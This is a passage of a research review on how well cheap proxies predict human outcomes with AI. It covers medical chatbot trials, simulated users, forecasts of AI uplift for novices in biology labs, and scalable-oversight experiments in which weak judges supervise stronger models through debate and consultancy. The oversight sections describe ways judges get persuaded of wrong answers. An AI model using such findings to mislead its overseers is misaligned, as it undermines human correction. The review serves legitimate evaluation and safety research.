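Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the users' results. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. They scored each model on the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. These scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of the people who had used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

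Some of that mismatch is noise. There were 40 questions for pneumonia but only six for tinnitus, and a model with a long-run accuracy of 80% on such questions would have a standard error of 16 percentage points on a set of six. The researchers also selected questions because they mentioned a condition, so the questions may not have tested the knowledge a patient would need. Better-matched questions might raise the correlation, but they couldn't correct the level error, because exam questions already contain the facts that users leave out.

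In the second test, the researchers replaced each participant with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It read the scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations.

| | Names a relevant condition | Picks the right course of action |
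|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation removed more than half of the level error that comes from testing the model alone for naming conditions, but none of it for the course of action. One likely reason is that a prompt can't remove GPT-4o's medical knowledge. Similarly, models told to answer as weak students still got nearly every question right.

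The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none, so repeating the runs can't show a designer what share of the public would choose wrongly.

Bean and colleagues call the simulated scores "only weakly predictive" of people's choice of action, based on regression slopes of 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. But a slope doesn't measure how closely two sets of scores are correlated. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means that real people did about 33 percentage points better on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. The published margins of error imply correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. With only ten scenarios, the true correlation behind an estimate of 0.7 could be anywhere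 from about 0.1 to 0.9, so this is slight evidence that the simulation ranked the scenarios usefully. There was no sign that it did so for naming conditions, where the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

### Old models, acted symptoms and web search

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the trial appeared in February 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge in the models was not what limited these users, since the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. A newer model could still help by asking better questions or giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

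Larger trials could settle this. One in China, with a target of 6,360 participants, finished in July 2025, and Syfrah (2025) reproduces its registration. Participants gave a first answer to one of 48 cases, then revised it using either DeepSeek's models or a search engine. Recording the first answer lets researchers measure how much each person gained, which wasn't possible in the British trial. The registration covers the design but not the results.

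The participants were also acting, so they felt no pain or fear and had a written description to consult. Real patients know their own symptoms but may not notice which ones matter. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Breda and colleagues avoided this problem by studying people with real symptoms.

Because the control group had access to the web, the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. But this access doesn't affect the gap between a model alone and a model with a user, which is what an evaluation designer needs to predict.

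A German trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), separated the two steps more cleanly. In it, 600 people judged how urgently a patient needed care, before and after seeing advice. The cases came from real patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The researchers entered each case themselves and showed participants only the result, so no participant could leave out a symptom. Advice from ChatGPT did not improve accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%.

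Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in earlier work, so its users gained about two-thirds of what they could have gained by always following advice of that quality. Ordinary people can evidently use good advice when it is presented suitably. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said they were overwhelmed by too much information, and some criticised generic responses. The trial doesn't show whether Ada's advantage came from its presentation or from better recommendations.

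### Chatbots that interview the user

By 2026, researchers had tested having the chatbot question users before answering, as a remedy for incomplete first messages. Breda and colleagues at Google offered a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash to users of the Fitbit app, and 13,917 people with real symptoms completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors ask about symptoms, and two chose their own questions.

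A response counted as correct if the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant. On average, the four versions with an interview were 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version. The versions that asked standard questions were correct 77.51% of the time and the versions that chose their own questions 72.07%, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer can therefore probably get most of the benefit of an interview without a fixed questionnaire.

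This is good evidence that interviews reduce the first loss, but it is little evidence about the second, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not what participants concluded from it. A list of five may make choosing harder. The results also come from a small part of the original group, since only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis and doctors reviewed 517 of those cases.

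In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a standard chatbot asked the user nothing in 90.1% of its first replies to people's own health questions, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to ask for context. People preferred the version that asked, but preference is a poor guide to accuracy. In the British trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had performed no better than that group.

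*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing this stage directly by checking whether a model asks key questions first, corrects unsafe plans and judges urgency sensibly when it is uncertain. Such a test needs no human participants and should predict the first loss better than an exam score, but it can't show which suggestion a user will believe.

### The same gap outside medicine

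Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, found a similar gap with ordinary exam questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU and had people answer them with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants could write whatever they liked to the chatbot and earned ten cents for each right answer. The main study had 650 participants.

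The usual benchmark format, in which the model replies with a single letter, missed the users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer in its own words cut the error to 10 points, and designers can make this change with almost no effort. But on individual questions, the model's accuracy still had a correlation of only about 0.45 with its users' accuracy. If the two had really been the same, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, even with so few answers per question.

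The benchmark also overstated the difference between the models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and by 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes noticed Llama's mistakes, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank when they asked it vague or incomplete questions. A company relying on the benchmark to choose between a large model and a cheap one could easily overestimate how much its customers would gain from the large one.

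Users failed in a different way from those in the medical trial. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the medical trial, a relevant condition had come up in at least half of the conversations after which the user failed to name one. A maths question has one answer to copy, while a chatbot that discusses symptoms usually offers several possibilities. Where users and chatbots fail together therefore depends on the task, and a designer has to study real conversations to find out.

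### Simulators trained on real conversations

Chang and colleagues then used simulated users to try to predict the accuracy of their real ones. They trained GPT-4o on the real conversations about 237 of the questions to write what each participant wrote next and choose the answer the participant chose. They tested it on the other 159 questions. The table compares its predictions of users' accuracy on each question with those of other methods.

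| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Average error | Correlation, Llama users | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
| Model alone, own words | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Earlier prompted simulator | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
| New simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| New simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

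Before training, the simulator greatly overestimated users' performance because it couldn't reproduce their mistakes. Training raised the correlation by more than 20 points for both chatbots. But the untrained simulator was hardly better than running the model alone in its own words for GPT-4o, and it was worse for Llama. Compared with running the model alone, the trained simulator raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.63 for GPT-4o's users, but only from 0.61 to 0.65 for Llama's.

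Later work has made trained simulators more lifelike. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation, and reports that it gives more realistic estimates of how well an assistant handles coding and maths problems than an assistant prompted to play the user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduced its successor, which generates 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Real conversations still outscored it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering the details of the task. As with simulated customers, a simulator that sounds natural may still give an inaccurate estimate of the assistant's success rate.

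There is some evidence that user simulators are more useful for training assistants when they learn from real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) had people compare an assistant trained with such a simulator to one trained with a role-playing model. People preferred the first assistant in 57.3% of comparisons. This advantage is modest, and it reflects which assistant people liked, not whether they ended up with correct answers.

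None of these results shows that a trained simulator would have predicted the medical trial's outcome. Chang and colleagues' simulator was trained on conversations with the same two chatbots it was tested on, about questions from the same subjects. A designer who wants to use a simulator for a new medical chatbot should first collect conversations between real people and several existing chatbots, train the simulator on the conversations with all but one of those chatbots, and check whether it predicts how well people do with the remaining one.

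## Expert forecasts of how novices would perform in a biology laboratory

A language model can play a customer or a patient in a conversation, but it can't show how a novice will perform in a laboratory, so a designer has to run the experiment or ask people who might know. In 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known.

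AI developers want to know whether their models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew how much of that knowledge a novice could turn into practical results.

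### The trial

For the experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 adults with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave all of them four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters off. The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals and equipment but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

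The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The table combines their results with the rounded figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% |
| Core task: cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Core task: molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
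| Core task: virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Extension task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome. It did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the others succeeded at cell culture. That difference was significant, but the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

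Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success, but it probably didn't triple it.

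### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects). They asked what percentage of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts, and its last column gives the second forecast divided by the first.

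| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| All 47 experts | 20% | 40% | 2.0 times |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The overall median forecast of 12% for the unaided novices was reasonable. Only five of the 76 succeeded (6.6%), and the 95% interval of about 3% to 14% includes the forecast. The AI group's 95% interval, about 2% to 13%, is far below the median forecast of 27% and below even the superforecasters' 16%.

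The overall forecast for the AI group was about 22 points too high. Around 5 of those points came from overestimating what novices could do without AI, and 16 came from overestimating the effect of AI, which the forecasters expected to add 15 points but which was slightly negative. These figures are differences between medians, so they describe the panel and not any one member of it. The superforecasters also erred mostly about the effect of AI, while the virologists erred mostly about what novices could do without it, which accounted for 23 of the 35 points by which their forecast for the AI group was too high.

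The virologists knew the work best and overestimated beginners the most, which fits the curse of expertise. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only about a third, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their pooled analysis (1.32 times). The superforecasters expected it to double. The interval around the estimate, 0.69 to 2.35, includes both forecasts, so it is too wide to show which group judged the effect of AI better. Still, a group can make a sensible forecast of how much a tool will change performance even when it badly misjudges the level of performance.

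Parry and colleagues describe the order of the three groups as robust. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples. This is suggestive but well short of the usual 95%, and none of their direct tests of differences between groups was significant. All the forecasts also concerned a single trial, and a group that habitually guesses low will look accurate in any trial where beginners do badly.

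*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides better evidence on expertise, from 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, as they did here. Knowing the field didn't make them more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. But the average forecast was a good guide to the real effect, so a designer can expect a panel to be more useful for identifying the best of several interventions than for predicting the size of its effect.

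### The designers' own forecast

The people who ran the trial also had to forecast the success rates, because the number of participants they needed depended on those rates. They drew on expert advice and pilot tests.

| | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
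| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Their forecasts were less accurate than the forecasting panel's, and they were less accurate for individual tasks than for the overall results. They expected cloning to be the easiest core task for unaided novices and the one where AI would help most, adding 27 points. Cloning was in fact much harder than cell culture, and it was the only core task on which the AI group did worse than the unaided group. They expected AI to add just 5 points on cell culture, but the AI group was 14 points ahead.

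Hong and colleagues write that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, given that people usually learn such skills from a mentor. Yet the 53% success rate they assumed when calculating their sample size was almost exactly right. Perhaps the experts they consulted expected a lower rate.

The trial was too small because the assumed baseline was too high. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate with the trial's kind of test, a designer needs about 95 people per group if 18.8% of unaided novices succeed, but about 350 if only 6.6% do. The researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore good evidence against the large effect the forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a small one.

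### How views changed afterwards

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters changed their minds more about novices. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, but now expected 7% to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They also agreed much more closely, with half putting the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. But they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and people on Angoff panels who share their estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

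The survey also asked forecasters what risk they would estimate given particular future results. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had used similar conditional questions. Answering such questions commits forecasters in advance to an interpretation of the result, so they can't later dismiss an unwelcome one as irrelevant.

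### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the trial, found a large benefit from AI. Novices worked on questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions.

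The headline 4.16-fold improvement in novices' accuracy with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22%.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology problem. The unaided group scored 58% and the aided group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have left little for AI to add. A forecast of AI's effect therefore depends heavily on what materials the unaided group already has.

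Even on computer-based tasks, the models' own scores were a poor predictor of how novices would do with them. On two of the benchmarks, models working alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices using AI scored 25% and 42%. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without, so a designer can't replace the test by asking participants how they think they did.

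### Why the two results don't contradict each other

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, as it did on the benchmarks, about 23% of the AI group would have succeeded, but only 5% did. The novices in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the reason for the gap has to lie in the tasks or the people.

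A benchmark requires only a correct answer, so a novice can give the model the whole question, precisely worded by an expert, and copy out the reply. Participants in the laboratory had no such question to copy. They had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the advice and carry it out. People who asked chatbots about medical symptoms missed correct answers because of failures at several of these stages, even though their task involved no manual work.

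If few novices can carry out a workable plan, giving many more of them a plan adds few successes. Suppose AI raises the share with a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and one in ten of those can carry it out. The share who succeed rises from 2% to 8%, which is a fourfold improvement but a gain of only 6 percentage points, compared with 60 points for having a plan. In a trial with 76 people per group, that would mean about six successes instead of one or two.

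Poor planning was an obstacle as well as lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the cloning task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Part of the task was planning that required only a computer, where a model ought to help most. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

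The models had often given wrong advice. If the 29 novices were typical, about 41% of novices with a sound plan could do the practical part, so better planning advice might have doubled the number who succeeded at this task. That estimate would be too high if the 29 were more capable than the rest, which they may have been. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The panel may therefore have given too much weight to one result from outdated models when it revised its forecast to 7%.

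It is less clear how much the novices' own use of the models explains why they gained so little from them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some of these skills best by watching. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less. People without it became more convinced that it would have helped, and like the experts, who weren't using the models either, they overestimated the benefit.

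The novices in the two studies also had different backgrounds. Half the laboratory participants came from biological subjects, while most of the benchmark questions went to people from subjects such as English or philosophy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which population, task, setting and AI system their findings apply to, and treat a single study as evidence about that combination only. Forecasters need the same information, because someone who pictures a biology student will give a different number from someone who pictures a philosophy graduate, even if they agree about everything else.

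### What to ask forecasters

A designer who asks only how much AI will help gets an answer that combines two beliefs, one about how novices will score without AI and one about how they will score with it. The virologists expected a gain of 10 percentage points and the superforecasters expected 8, but their forecasts of the unaided score were 22 points apart. A designer who asks for the unaided score first, and then the aided score, can see which belief caused an error and correct it without changing the other.

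A designer can also check the baseline before the main study. In a pilot with 20 unaided novices, one success or none would be about seven times as likely if the true rate were 6.6% as if it were 18.8%. Such a result would have been a strong warning, though not proof. According to METR, the full trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so even an expensive pilot could pay for itself.

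Baselines can also be too high, leaving AI little room to make a difference. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work. Participants had two attempts and some help from an expert when they got stuck. Three of the five without AI completed the task, compared with four of the five with AI. The researchers recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI.

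The larger trial shows that this isn't enough. Hardly anyone completed its core tasks with or without AI, so the trial couldn't measure a modest effect. A designer needs a task with a low forecast for the unaided group and a much higher one for the aided group. If forecasters can't name such a task, it helps to split a long task into parts that people can attempt separately, as Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest, and to score each part.

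Panels tend to expect too much, so designers should reduce the forecast gain before using it to plan a study. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to shrink forecasts and give more weight to forecasters with good records. If earlier panels had predicted gains twice as large as the real ones, a designer starting from this panel's 12% and 27% would halve the gain and plan for 12% and 19.5%. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the study would then need about 400 people per group instead of about 115.

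Forecasters should also say how much they expect people to differ from one another, because average success rates don't show this. In the internet group, about 14 of the 76 people succeeded at cloning and about 9 at virus production. If those successes had been independent, one or two people would have managed both, but five did. In the AI group, about two people would have managed both if the successes had been independent, and four did. A few capable or persistent novices accounted for much of the success, so a designer who multiplied accurate forecasts for the separate tasks would still have greatly underestimated how many people would complete both.

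An evaluator can ask forecasters what share of novices will complete none, one, two or all three of the tasks, with and without AI. The answers give both the average and the spread, so they show whether a forecaster expects AI to help most novices a little or a few of them a great deal. Those two patterns can produce the same average score, but the second may matter more to a developer worried about misuse.

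## Weak AI models as stand-ins for human judges

Assessors in the laboratory trial could check whether a novice had completed a task, but people who judge AI answers often can't check whether an answer is right. Developers train models partly on human judgments, and a judge who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes reward the wrong one. Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to keep these judgments accurate even when the model has more knowledge of the subject than the judge.

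Developers want to know whether these methods work before they have to rely on them. Testing them requires questions with known answers, but a judge who already knows the answers doesn't need the method. Researchers therefore take questions that experts have answered and give them to a judge who is too weak to answer them alone. This judge stands in for a future supervisor whose AI system outperforms every available expert.

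Much of this research concerns debate, in which two strong models, usually copies of the same one, argue for opposing answers and the judge decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model.

### Four ways to make a judge weak

| Judge | What the judge lacks | Whose performance it may predict |
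|---|---|---|
| Lay person with expert questions | Specialist knowledge | Non-specialists who check answers in an unfamiliar field |
| Judge who can't see the source text | Information | Supervisors who depend on quotations from records they haven't read |
| Judge with a strict time limit | Time | Hurried reviewers who could do the task if they had longer |
| Smaller AI model | Knowledge and reasoning ability | People, but only if they respond to arguments as the model does |

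Hiding the text or limiting the time creates a gap that the judge could close by reading more. We can therefore learn little from such experiments about a supervisor who can read an entire proof, spend a week on it and still not follow it. Lay people and smaller models are closer to that supervisor's position because they lack ability as well as information. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn that success with artificially limited information may not carry over to harder real problems.

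Researchers can also withhold tools from the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to the models arguing about mathematics problems but not to the judge.

### Sandwiching a model between lay people and experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design known as sandwiching in 2021. A researcher picks a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then check how well they did.

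Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using existing answer keys instead of the experts. One group of five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, with a chatbot's help, then another 100 without it. A second group did the same with QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. This group had five minutes per question, although reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

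| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, which seemed to show that lay people could supervise it to some extent. Bowman and colleagues noted that participants cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. But in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, people were right more often when they had talked to the model less. They suggest the simpler explanation that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

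A rough calculation supports this. If people know some of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43%. If they use their own answers on those questions and the model's on the other 57%, where the model is right 57.2% of the time, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. The calculation is optimistic, because the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know. On QuALITY it gives 72%, below the actual 77%. In that task, participants could check the model's quotations against the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers.

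This strategy stops being useful as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would score about 97%, but they would catch none of its errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

The results also depend on who counts as a lay person. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group because they beat the model, scoring 84% and 89% without help. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion makes sense for an experiment that needs weak judges, though the researchers acknowledge the selection effect. A designer who wants to predict how a randomly hired group of raters will perform should keep high scorers in.

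### Choosing questions that non-experts fail

A researcher can exclude questions that are too easy instead of people who are too good. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and experts in the same field and skilled non-experts tried to answer them. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, the non-experts had doctorates in other sciences and unrestricted internet access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right on the main set of 448, compared with 65% for experts. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34% on average.

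Most AI developers use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Sanity Checks* describes it as the questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. This kind of filter selects hard questions, but it also makes them look harder than they are, because it keeps some that the non-experts missed through bad luck.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 four-option questions. Non-experts can only guess on half of them, and have a 55% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Three non-experts try every question, and the designer keeps the questions that at least two of them get wrong.

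| | Guessing questions | Easier questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Questions kept | 422 | 213 | 635 |
| Score of the original three on the kept questions | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Expected score of new non-experts on the kept questions | 25% | 55% | 35% |

The filter made the test harder, lowering the expected score from 40% to 35%. But a designer who reported the original three people's score would put it at 20%, which is below blind guessing. The reported score is also too low when a designer keeps questions that a small model missed on a single attempt and reports that attempt. To find the real score, the designer has to test people or models that played no part in choosing the questions.

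Selecting questions can also make experts look more accurate. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, compared with 65% on the main set. Some of that difference must come from the selection rule, which favoured questions the experts had got right. The rule was probably looser than *Sanity Checks* suggests, because the experts' accuracy on Diamond isn't 100%. *USA* gives 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, but those are the main-set scores, so a designer who copied them would have the wrong baseline for both groups.

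### Replacing human judges with models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers began to use weak models as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

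Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but this was easy to achieve because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone was a harder baseline to beat, and how debate compared with it depended on what the judge lacked.

When the debaters had read an article that the judge hadn't seen, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. It helped by passing on information from the article, but some of that information was lost, and judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

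The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when the judge was less capable than the debaters but could see everything they saw. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. A researcher who tested debate only with articles hidden from the judge would have been too optimistic about debate between models that reason better than their judge.

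In another comparison, the strong model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When it argued alone, it persuaded the weak judges about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued the other side, the judges became slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to using a judge's accuracy to compare such methods. If a model is right more than 90% of the time, a judge that believes everything it says will also be right more than 90% of the time, even though the judge supervises nothing. The researchers propose measuring how much higher the judge scores the model when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. A judge that believes everything gets zero on this measure. In their small test on mathematics problems, debate still did better than consultancy.

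### Debates about code and logic

By 2026, researchers were studying why debate helped some weak judges and not others. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model write a program or solve a logic puzzle. A copy of that model, the critic, then decided whether the answer was right and argued for its view, and a weaker model, the judge, gave the verdict. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only the first model defending its own answer.

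The judges were scored with macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 combines the share the judge caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for right answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked the claims, consultancy | Checked the claims, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
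| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge had verified the claims itself when its verdict was correct. The judges that gained from debate nearly always had verified them. The other two often just summarised what the critic had said.

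In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number, *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, and the judge approved the program when there was no critic. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, so a request with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 is impossible. The judge worked through that example and changed its verdict. In a failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code handled zero separately.

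Debate also helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's ability to solve the problems was a poor predictor of how much it gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles alone but gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The tasks differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a designer should consider how a stand-in checks arguments as well as its test score.

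This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The Qwen gain also shrank when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, partly because the original prompt had lowered the judge's score in the consultancy condition. In the three pairs that benefited, a single message from the critic worked as well as a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This practical result looks more solid than the explanation.

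The study had no human judges. A person might check a three-node counterexample as carefully as Opus 4.5 did or skim it as gpt-oss-20B did, and a designer can't tell from the models' results which is more likely.

### When people check a model that is usually right

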